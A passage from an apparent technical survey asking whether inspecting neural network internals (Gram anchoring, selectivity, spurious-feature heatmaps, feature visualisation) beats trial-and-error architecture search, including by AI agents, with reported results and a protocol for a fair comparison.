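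The finished DINOv3 scored 55.9 on ADE20k, compared with 49.5 for DINOv2. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss, since DINOv3 is also six times as large and had more training data. But without Gram anchoring, DINOv3 scored only 50.3. If the two evaluations are comparable, most of the improvement over DINOv2 depended on fixing the patch similarities.

The falling segmentation score would have prompted some change even without the maps. The obvious change was to stop training early, which would have given up the later gains in image recognition. The maps showed that the relations between patches had gone wrong, and the loss acts directly on those relations. Few cases have such a close match between what researchers saw and what they changed. Siméoni and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics was not new, because researchers had already compared Gram matrices to transfer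 the style of one image to another. Their contribution was to use an earlier version of the same network as the reference.

### Later tests of Gram anchoring

Siméoni and colleagues saw the deterioration only in long training runs with models of more than about 300 million parameters. When they trained smaller models to imitate the largest one, patch similarities stayed consistent, so they left Gram anchoring out. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, tested Gram anchoring on smaller models trained only on ImageNet and found that its effect depended on model size and the choice of Gram teacher.

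They first trained four sizes of vision transformer with and without iBOT. Adding iBOT improved classification, segmentation and object detection at every size, but its effect on local information depended on model size. They measured this effect by cutting out part of an image, enlarging it, and checking whether each of its patches most resembled a patch in the correct part of the original. In the two smaller models, iBOT reduced the share of correct matches by 12 and 17 percentage points. In the two larger ones, it increased the share by 3 and 4 percentage points.

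They then added Gram anchoring for the last 40 of 300 epochs, using either a Gram teacher trained with iBOT, as in DINOv3, or one trained without it. The results for the base-size model include a score for tracking objects through videos, which also relies on matching patches:

| Gram teacher | Video tracking | Correct patch matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 24.8% |
| Trained with iBOT | 57.6 | 30.1% |
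| Trained without iBOT | 61.4 | 40.8% |

Both Gram teachers helped, but the one trained without iBOT helped much more. Weng and colleagues suggest that Gram anchoring can only preserve what the Gram teacher has. A teacher trained with iBOT may already have lost some ability to match patches.

In the large model, the Gram teacher trained with iBOT improved segmentation and detection but made tracking worse. The teacher trained without iBOT improved tracking but made segmentation and detection somewhat worse. That teacher also made the colours and textures of a patch easier to recover with a linear probe, even though fewer patches matched correctly. A clean similarity map therefore doesn't guarantee that patch vectors still describe what the patches look like. These results don't contradict the DINOv3 findings, since the original fault appeared only in models larger than this one.

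*HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) used Gram anchoring to train a network on microscope images of tumour tissue. The network has 1.1 billion parameters and learned from 500 million image tiles. The team adopted this loss because of the DINOv3 diagnosis, so another group's inspection of features guided their training.

Hospitals use different stains and scanners, and a network may group images by hospital instead of by tissue. The robustness index measures this by looking at the tiles whose vectors are closest to a given tile. It counts neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital ($SO$) and neighbours with a different class from the same hospital ($OS$):

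$$R=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

If a tile has eight neighbours of the first kind and two of the second, $R$ is 0.8. The researchers compared the network before and after a final stage of training with the Gram loss:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness index, average of three datasets | 0.881 | 0.892 |
| Robustness index, breast cancer dataset | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Classification and segmentation, average | 0.776 | 0.780 |
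| Predicting gene activity, average correlation | 0.414 | 0.404 |
| Predicting gene activity in colon tumours | 0.303 | 0.261 |

Robustness improved slightly, but gene prediction got worse, especially for colon tumours. Some of these changes could have come from the lower learning rate rather than the Gram loss. The final stage added 20,000 training steps and cut the base learning rate to less than a sixth of its earlier value, and Li and colleagues don't report a network that had the same extra training without the Gram loss.

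### Whether readable features make a better network

In DINOv3, training that produced cleaner similarity maps also improved segmentation. A designer might conclude that features are generally better when people can read them more easily. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested a version of this idea in *Selectivity considered harmful* by training image classifiers to have more or less selective channels.

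A channel is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class than to the others. Such channels are appealing to anyone inspecting a network, because they seem to have a simple meaning, such as "dog detector". Leavitt and Morcos averaged each channel's activation for every class and calculated

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the average for the class with the strongest response and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average over all other classes. A channel that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. The index is 0 for a channel that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a channel that responds to only one.

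They then added the average selectivity of the network, $\mu_{SI}$, to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective channels, and a negative one penalises them. Changing selectivity during training is a better test than removing selective channels from a trained network, because the remaining channels may depend on the removed ones or duplicate them.

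For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Penalising selectivity with $\alpha$ set to −1 lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was still about the same as with ordinary training, and it declined only when selectivity fell further. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% at the strongest.

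Two other networks gained no accuracy from lower selectivity, but most of their selectivity could be removed with little or no loss. ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5. A network similar to VGG-16 lost only about 1 point of accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 10. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in both.

A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading a selective response over several channels, so that no single channel looks selective. To check this, the researchers searched for the most selective weighted combinations of channels. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the network had not simply spread the selectivity across channels.

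These results don't apply to every kind of readability. A channel that detects fur is easy to understand, but its selectivity index would be low because it responds to many animals. The experiments covered only convolutional image classifiers, but they show that a designer shouldn't prefer a change just because it gives each channel a more obvious meaning. DINOv3's maps were a useful guide because the researchers had a separate segmentation score that fell as the maps got worse.

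### Penalising reliance on a spurious feature

A network can also score well by relying on a spurious feature, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Test images from the same source usually contain the same cue, so the test score doesn't reveal the problem.

A heatmap sometimes shows which parts of an image a network relies on. One simple method calculates how much the network's prediction would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. If the highlighted area in an X-ray is on a metal tag instead of the bone, the network may be using the tag to make its prediction.

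Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made the heatmap part of the training loss. They demonstrated the method on handwritten digits, with a small grey square added to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade encoded the digit $y$ as $255-25y$, so it was 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7. In the test images, the shades were random.

The network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. On digits without squares, the same design classified 96% of the test images correctly. In one example, the first network mistook a 7 for a 3, and the heatmap highlighted the square in the corner.

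The researchers then marked the squares as irrelevant and retrained the network. For one image, the new loss is

$$L=-\sum_k y_k\log\hat y_k+\lambda_1\sum_d\Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_i$. The middle term is new and penalises the network's sensitivity only to pixels in the marked region, because its mask $A_d$ is 1 if pixel $d$ is in that region and 0 elsewhere.

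Suppose a square covers 16 pixels and the gradient at each is 0.02. With $\lambda_1$ at 1,000, the value used in most of the experiments, the penalty is 1,000 × 16 × 0.02², or 6.4. Halving the gradients would reduce it to 1.6. Training with the penalty returned accuracy on the test images to the level for ordinary digits.

Choosing $\lambda_1$ is difficult because held-out images contain the same misleading squares, so a network that uses the squares would still score well. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the classification loss and the new penalty are about equal. If the penalty is far larger, the network doesn't learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

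The method doesn't always need a mask for every image. In an artificial dataset, two rules predicted the class equally well, one based on the corners of the image and one on three pixels at the top. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. Marking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, led the network to use the top pixels instead. Fifty marked images were enough if the researchers included them in every training batch.

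These experiments show that the penalty works when someone knows what to mark. The researchers had added the grey squares themselves, so the experiments didn't test whether heatmaps can reveal an unknown problem.

### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining only a network's last layer can reduce its reliance on a spurious feature without heatmaps. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network normally, then discard its last layer and train a new one on a small dataset in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

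One of their tests used Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern, so a classifier could label 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone. Average accuracy hides this problem if the test data has the same pattern, so researchers measure accuracy separately for each combination of bird type and background and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy.

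The researchers compared their method with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on groups that do badly. Average accuracy is in brackets:

| Task (spurious feature) | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour (gender) | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
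| Contradiction between sentences (words such as "no") | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| Toxic comments (groups mentioned) | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four tasks. It also needs group labels only for a small validation set, whereas Group DRO needs one for every training example. Both methods reduced average accuracy, as expected when the spurious feature is useful for most examples.

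The method works because ordinary training had already produced the features needed to recognise the birds, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the networks' internal features and found that the probes could often recover the relevant information. The new last layer is essentially such a probe, trained on balanced data and kept in the network. Last-layer retraining therefore needs no heatmaps, but inspection still guided it, since Kirichenko and colleagues say these findings inspired their method. Other researchers had already retrained last layers for related purposes, so someone might have tried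 this method without the probes.

Retraining the last layer can't help if the earlier layers haven't learned the right features. In one test, each image had a simple digit in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in the training data, probes recovered much less information about the vehicle.

The method also gave smaller gains on other kinds of changed data. The researchers took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on a mixture of ordinary photographs and copies with altered textures. They compared it with a network trained entirely on the same mixture:

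| | ImageNet | Artistic versions (ImageNet-R) | Damaged images (ImageNet-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| New last layer | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network trained on the mixture | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

The new last layer achieved almost all of the possible gain on artistic images but little of the possible gain on damaged ones. Handling blur and noise apparently requires changing earlier layers.

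Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on more realistic medical data. They found that it can raise worst-group accuracy while leaving the network susceptible to spurious correlations, so a better worst-group score does not prove that a network has stopped using the wrong cue.

The heatmap penalty requires someone to mark where the spurious feature is, which is easy for a tag in a corner but impractical for a feature spread over the whole image, such as blur. Last-layer retraining doesn't require the feature's location, but it does require examples in which the feature and the label don't go together. If such examples are available, last-layer retraining is easier to try first, because it has one setting to tune and takes minutes on a single graphics card. Both methods usually depend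 on someone already knowing what the spurious feature is.

### Finding a spurious feature that nobody suspects

A well-known demonstration used explanations to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would also help someone who did not know what to look for.

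They deliberately trained faulty classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In each case they added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on the added cue, they added the cue to images that it had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% switched to the cue's class, they counted the classifier as faulty. They also trained normal classifiers, for which the figure was below 10%.

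The researchers tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

Heatmaps highlighted the tag when a faulty classifier received an image containing it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the hand X-rays. But they also highlighted the tag for normal classifiers that didn't use it, scoring 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. So a highlighted tag is a reason to test the network, for example by removing the tag, but not proof that the network relies on it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

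A user who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only images without it, so the researchers compared heatmaps from faulty and normal classifiers on such images. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps were only weakly similar (0.32 to 0.42), so the fault changed them. But a practitioner usually has no normal classifier to compare with, and nothing in these heatmaps indicates the missing tag.

An experiment with 200 people tested this more directly. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers told some of them that the classifier might rely on a spurious feature. The median ratings were:

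| Explanation | Normal, not told | Faulty, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been told were less enthusiastic about the faulty classifier when they had an explanation, but their median rating was neutral, not a rejection. Participants who had been told rejected it only with concept activation. This method has an advantage here because it tests a named concept, but that also means it can't reveal a feature that nobody thinks to test.

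*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the spurious feature is unknown, and concludes, more optimistically, that some "may be effective" at detecting it. However, a person can miss evidence of a fault even when the explanation contains it, so such scores can't replace experiments with users.

Another option is to produce several networks that rely on different features, for a person to compare. In 2017, Ross and colleagues trained a network, automatically marked the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained a second network with the penalty, and repeated the process. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits, although nobody had marked the squares. Some later networks used the squares again, so a person would still have to choose among the networks. The researchers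 did not test whether people choose well.

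## Testing inspection against trial and error

Inspection can only improve a design if people read the pictures correctly and then make better changes than they would have found by trying variants. Researchers have tested how well people read the pictures but have rarely compared inspection with trial and error.

### Whether people read the pictures correctly

If feature visualisations show what a channel responds to, someone who has seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph will affect the channel. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), using Inception V1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers often study.

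The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, covering a 90 by 90 pixel square in a different place on each copy. One square left the channel as active as possible, and the other reduced its activity as much as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time. One group saw nine feature visualisations of the channel as a guide. Other groups saw photographs that strongly activated it, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs, and one group had no guide. Each group had 50 online participants.

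Participants were right 68% of the time with feature visualisations, 66% to 67% with the other pictures, and 60% with none. Feature visualisations helped, but no more than ordinary photographs did. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object hidden would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and did best with photographs, scoring 73%, compared with 69% with feature visualisations and 62% without a guide.

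The channels were a random sample, and many responded to something hard to name. A designer who studies only channels with clear pictures might predict them better, but those channels may not be typical of the network.

Larger and newer networks are no easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine classifiers with more than 1,900 participants. After seeing images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, participants chose which of two new photographs activated it more. When the example images were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Accuracy was no higher for a ConvNeXt with 89 million weights than for Inception V1 with 6.8 million, and it didn't improve when the training set grew from 1 million to 400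 million images.

That 80% depended on using the most extreme photographs in the dataset as test images. When the test images were slightly less extreme, accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it was close to chance. People could recognise what activated a unit most strongly but had much more trouble predicting its response to other images.

A feature visualisation can also be unrelated to what a channel normally does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed this by adding a small circuit to Inception V1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image produced during feature visualisation. The circuit passes on the channel's normal response to photographs, but for synthetic images it passes on the response of a decoy filter. The visualisation therefore shows whatever pattern the researchers chose for the decoy, such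 as the Mona Lisa. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Designers who train their own networks needn't worry about such deception, but Geirhos and colleagues also found problems in unmodified networks. In the first two thirds of Inception V1, photographs of a class produced activity no more like that of the class's synthetic image than photographs of other classes did. ResNet-50 had 156 channels that stayed at zero for every ImageNet training image, yet their feature visualisations looked normal, so a designer who relied on the visualisations would miss these dead channels.

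Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks in which feature visualisation is more reliable, and don't consider the method a "dead end". The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a related project to estimate automatically how well people will understand a unit, and to use that estimate during training. Such training would need a check on accuracy, because Leavitt and Morcos found that accuracy fell when they rewarded selective channels.

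Most of the design cases relied on simpler evidence than feature visualisation, such as activation maps and token norms, which directly record what the network computed for a real image. The researchers usually confirmed these observations with a measurement, such as the distance between channels in ConvNeXt or the distribution of norms in DINOv2. Even the deconvnet pictures of 2013 started from activations on real photographs. The human studies therefore do little to undermine those diagnoses, but they are a stronger argument against changing a layer on the grounds that the synthetic image of one channel looks wrong.

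A correct diagnosis may still not be worth the effort, because trial and error might have found an equally good design.

### Architecture search and random search

Neural architecture search automates trial and error. A person defines a search space, for example by listing the layers a network may use and how they can connect. A program then trains candidates from that space, scores them and uses the scores to choose what to try next.

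Early architecture searches took a huge amount of computing time. *Ablate, Variate, and Contemplate* (Cashman, Perer and colleagues, 2019) cites one that took 1,800 GPU days and another that took 3,150, or more than eight years on one graphics card. Later methods reduced the computing time by training one large network that contains all the candidates, so that each candidate can reuse that network's weights.

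It wasn't clear how much the search strategies themselves contributed. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared them with choosing candidates at random and stopping the worst ones early. Random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on a language benchmark and on CIFAR-10. When random search shared weights between candidates, it set a new record for architecture search on the language benchmark. A designer who wants to show that inspection beats search should therefore include random search as a baseline, just as a pruning study should include random pruning.

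NAS-Bench-201 makes it possible to see how much a perfect search could gain. Its creators trained all 15,625 networks in a small search space, so anyone can look up the best one. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) gives these test accuracies, where ImageNet16-120 is a reduced version of ImageNet with tiny images:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
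| Found by ENAS | 53.89% | 13.96% | 14.84% |
| Found by DARTS | 54.30% | 15.61% | 16.32% |
| Found by DrNAS | 94.36% | 73.51% | 46.34% |
| Best network in the space | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

DrNAS found an almost optimal network, while the better-known ENAS and DARTS did far worse than a plain ResNet. But even the best network in the search space would have beaten the ResNet by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on the hardest dataset. The search space limits the gain, and inspection may be most useful for suggesting designs outside it. A search could have added register tokens to DINOv2 only if someone had included extra tokens among the options.

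### Learning from many networks, or one change at a time

Trial and error can also reveal general rules instead of a single winner. In 2020, researchers at Facebook used it to design RegNet, a family of image classifiers. They started with a space of about 10¹⁸ possible networks and tested restrictions on it, such as requiring later stages to have more channels. For each version of the space, they trained a random sample of 500 networks and calculated

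$$F(e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[e_i<e]$$

which is the share of the $n$ networks whose error $e_i$ is below $e$. Suppose five networks from one space have errors of 40%, 42%, 45%, 48% and 50%, and five from a restricted space have errors of 41%, 41%, 42%, 43% and 44%. The first space contains the single best network, but only two of its five networks have errors below 45%, compared with all five from the restricted space. A designer would do better to continue in the restricted space, because a typical network there is better and the one at 40% may have been lucky.

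The researchers kept restrictions that maintained or improved the distribution, and reduced the space to about 3 × 10⁸ networks. The sampled networks were small and trained for only 10 epochs, so training 500 of them took about as much computation as five full training runs of ResNet-50. The researchers also looked at plots, but these showed the networks' structures and scores rather than what the networks had learned. One plot showed that the best networks' channel counts rose roughly in a straight line with depth.

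The original ConvNeXt of 2022 came from a different kind of trial and error. Its designers, at Facebook and the University of California, Berkeley, modified a ResNet-50 step by step to make it more like a vision transformer. They trained each new version three times and averaged its ImageNet accuracy:

| Version after each change | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1% |
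| Modern training methods | 78.8% |
| Different number of blocks in each stage | 79.4% |
| First layer with 4 by 4 filters at stride 4 | 79.5% |
| Filters that each process one channel, and more channels | 80.5% |
| Blocks that expand the channels and then reduce them | 80.6% |
| 7 by 7 filters, earlier in each block | 80.6% |
| GELU instead of ReLU, and fewer of them | 81.3% |
| Fewer and different normalisation layers | 81.5% |
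| Separate layers for downsampling | 82.0% |

Almost half of the 5.9-point gain came from better training. Changes to the architecture added the other 3.2 points, which put the network ahead of Swin, a comparable transformer that scored 81.3%. Returning to AlexNet's first-layer stride did not reduce accuracy.

The designers also used judgement when they moved the large filters within each block. The move temporarily lowered accuracy to 79.9%, but it reduced the computation enough to allow bigger filters. A program that rejected every drop in accuracy would have discarded this change. The designers took most of their ideas from transformers and didn't need to look inside the ResNet. But their experiments didn't include masked pre-training, so they had little chance of finding the collapsed channels that led to ConvNeXt V2.

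### AI agents as designers

Since 2025, AI agents have taken over more of this work. An agent is a language model that can write code, run experiments and decide what to do next. It can invent new layers instead of choosing from a list, which removes one of the main limits of earlier searches.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system built to improve DeltaNet, a language model that uses linear attention. The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, then retrained the most promising designs at larger sizes. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best design beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points across 14 tests, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a model designed by people.

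Most of that gain was on the eight tests that the system had used during the search, where the best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points. On six new tests, it led by only 0.25 points. The choice of tests could explain the difference, but choosing among many candidates would also tend to produce a smaller gain on new tests. The five finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet.

The agents in this system learned from scores, training curves, comparisons between related designs and about 100 research papers. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to classify where each idea came from. It attributed 52% to the papers, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, the share from experiments was higher, at 45%. This suggests that analysing results helped, but the results were mostly scores rather than pictures of what the networks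 had learned. The designing agent in *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) similarly receives earlier code, training logs and scores in its prompt.

A more recent search needed far fewer candidates. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used a team of 16 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a background in a different field. In 80 rounds, the team trained 63 candidates with 150 million parameters each. If computation is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, training all 63 took about as much computation as training one model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

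The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2, which stores earlier tokens in a matrix, and added a vector that provides the same context to every query. Both designs received equal training computation at the larger size:

| 1.3 billion parameters | Gated DeltaNet-2 | The agents' design |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 52.7% | 54.5% |
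| Retrieval from artificial texts | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Retrieval from real texts | 32.5% | 33.4% |

The new design was better on every measure, though each result is a single figure with no spread over repeated runs. Its lead in retrieval looked much larger on the quick test that guided the agents during the search, where the small model's score rose from 28.9% to 50.0%. On the full test, it rose only from 25.8% to 29.8%. The two tests measure retrieval differently, so the gap is not necessarily due to chance, but a designer should not assume that a gain on the quick test will be as large on the full one.

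The agents also diagnosed faults without looking inside a network. One version updated the matrix before the vector, which improved perplexity but made reasoning and retrieval worse. Another agent concluded from these results that the vector should be updated first, and the final design used that order. Fu and colleagues had used test scores in a similar way to design H3. A control group without pictures can therefore still reason about why a design fails.

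The score limits what such a search can find. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only language modelling, the agents found a small model with better perplexity on LAMBADA (46.4 versus 52.3) but worse retrieval (26.7% versus 29.8%). Inspection has an advantage when a fault barely affects the score, as with the droplets in StyleGAN.

Agents can also leave part of the design to a conventional search. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designed a network and listed alternatives for each part, then an evolutionary search combined them. Each task allowed at most 320 trial runs of up to one hour on a single graphics card. The method beat published results, including designs by experts, on 11 of 17 tasks. On one of them, classifying images projected onto a sphere, the search reduced the error from 45.1% for the language model's own design to 38.7%.

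A large improvement means little if the starting network was poor. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) reports that agents improved a small network from 18.91% to 94.11% on CIFAR-10. The plain ResNet in NAS-Bench-201 scores 93.97%, so most of the 75-point gain reflects a very weak start, although the networks differ in size and training.

### Separating architecture from tuning

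An agent that rewrites training code may also change the learning rate and other settings, known as hyperparameters. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) examines whether agents search for architectures or "merely adjust hyperparameters".

Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, tested this with four conditions. An agent could change anything in the first condition and only the hyperparameters in the second. The third chose architectures at random, and the fourth kept the original network. Each search made about 100 five-minute attempts, and Wijaya repeated each kind three to five times. The score was the number of bits needed to predict each byte of new data, so lower is better.

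On English text, the original network scored 1.153. Tuning the hyperparameters alone lowered this to 1.147, and also allowing changes to the architecture lowered it to 1.123, so the architecture accounted for about 81% of the gain. On SMILES strings, which describe molecules as text, tuning the hyperparameters alone worked better. It improved the score by about 0.015, compared with 0.010 for the agent that could change everything. That agent used attempts on architecture changes that would have been more useful for tuning.

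The short training time is a weakness. When Wijaya trained 20 architectures for both five minutes and two hours, the two rankings correlated at only 0.54. Short runs can therefore identify large differences but often put similar designs in the wrong order.

None of these conditions involved inspection, but a similar experiment could isolate its effect. Two groups of designers would have the same options and the same number of attempts, but only one group could look inside the networks.

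### When people with visual tools met search

Visualisation researchers have built tools that let people take part in architecture search. Their studies come closest to directly comparing inspection with trial and error, although the tools mostly show the structures and scores of many networks rather than what each has learned.

Cashman and colleagues built REMAP, which displays trained networks as circles on a chart of accuracy against size. The user picks a promising network, and the tool can remove each of its layers in turn, make small random changes to it or build a new network to the user's specification. Four experienced designers used REMAP to find classifiers for CIFAR-10. The researchers collected the designers' opinions but didn't report how accurate their networks were, so the study can't show whether the designers did better than a program.

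In earlier interviews, all four had said that a person would not improve on automated search given clean data and enough time and computation. Three thought a person could help when resources were limited, by directing the search to promising areas. Inspection is also most plausibly useful when resources are limited.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Analysis of Neural Architecture Spaces for Summarizing Design Principles*, compared a person's design with one found by a search. Their tool, ArchExplorer, groups networks by structure and colours them by accuracy. One expert noticed that networks with max pooling near the end were less accurate than those with it near the beginning. To find out why, the researchers compared activation maps from one network of each kind on 100 images. The active area was imprecise in 49% of images for the network with late pooling and 14% for the one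 with early pooling. They concluded that late pooling probably lets in irrelevant background.

Another expert used the tool to derive five rules from the networks in NAS-Bench-201, then designed a network that followed them. Yuan and colleagues compared it with the best network that recent searches had found for CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Found by search | Designed by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 85.3% | 85.3% |
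| Cars | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| Covid | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Textures | 56.6% | 58.9% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Blood cells | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| Scenes | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Average | 84.4% | 85.4% |

The expert's design was at least as good on every dataset and needed slightly less computation. But the search had optimised its network for CIFAR-10, while the expert was looking for rules that would apply more widely. The expert could also learn from the accuracies of thousands of trained networks, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to train them. No expert was given the same data without the visual tool, so the rules might have been just as easy to derive from a table.

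The researchers also gave all eight of their rules to an existing search program, LaNAS, which skipped any network that broke them. In one search space, LaNAS with the rules tried 400 networks in 822 GPU hours and reached 98.10%. Without them, it tried 800 in 1,635 hours and reached 97.99%. This suggests that the rules can halve the computing time, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how well the ordinary search had done after its first 400 networks. If it had reached 97.99% by then, the rules saved no computing time.

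CNNPruner's comparison of a user with automatic halving had a similar weakness, because the program could not make the smaller cuts that helped the user.

### How to run a fair comparison

A fair test would need designers, people or AI agents, who differ only in what they can see. It could work as follows:

1. Give every designer the same starting network, the same goal and the same number of training runs of equal length.
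2. Divide the designers into two groups at random. Both groups see scores and training curves, but only one sees activation maps, norms and other internal measurements. Run a random search with the same budget for comparison.
3. Let each designer choose a final network using validation data, and keep a separate test set hidden.
4. Retrain each final network several times with new random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. Then score it on the test set.
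5. Compare the average results of the groups, and report the designers' time and the computation needed to produce the pictures.

The control group matters because people can solve part of a problem without pictures. In the 2021 experiment on feature visualisation, people shown pictures scored 68%, which is 18 points above chance. The group without pictures scored 60%, so the pictures added 8 points.

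The test should also use several starting networks, including some without an obvious internal fault. If the organisers chose only networks with dead channels, the group with activation maps would have an unrealistic advantage. Including networks without faults would show how often the maps lead designers to make unnecessary repairs. Each group needs several designers, because one skilled person could otherwise decide the result.

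### How large a gain can come from chance

Two training runs of the same design rarely give exactly the same accuracy. A designer who tries many variants and keeps the best is therefore likely to keep a lucky one. Suppose $n$ variants are equally good and their scores differ only through random noise that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. On average, the best will appear better than the true accuracy by

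$$\sigma m_n,\qquad m_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. For 20 variants, $m_n$ is about 1.87. If the noise is 0.2 points, the best variant will appear about 0.37 points better than average, although it isn't better at all. Other numbers of variants give:

| Variants tried | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
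|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected false gain, in points | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Retraining the winner with new seeds removes this bias, because the new results don't depend on the luck of the first run. In the example, its expected lead would fall to zero. If the variants' true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 20 would appear about 0.53 points above average, and about half of that lead would remain after retraining.

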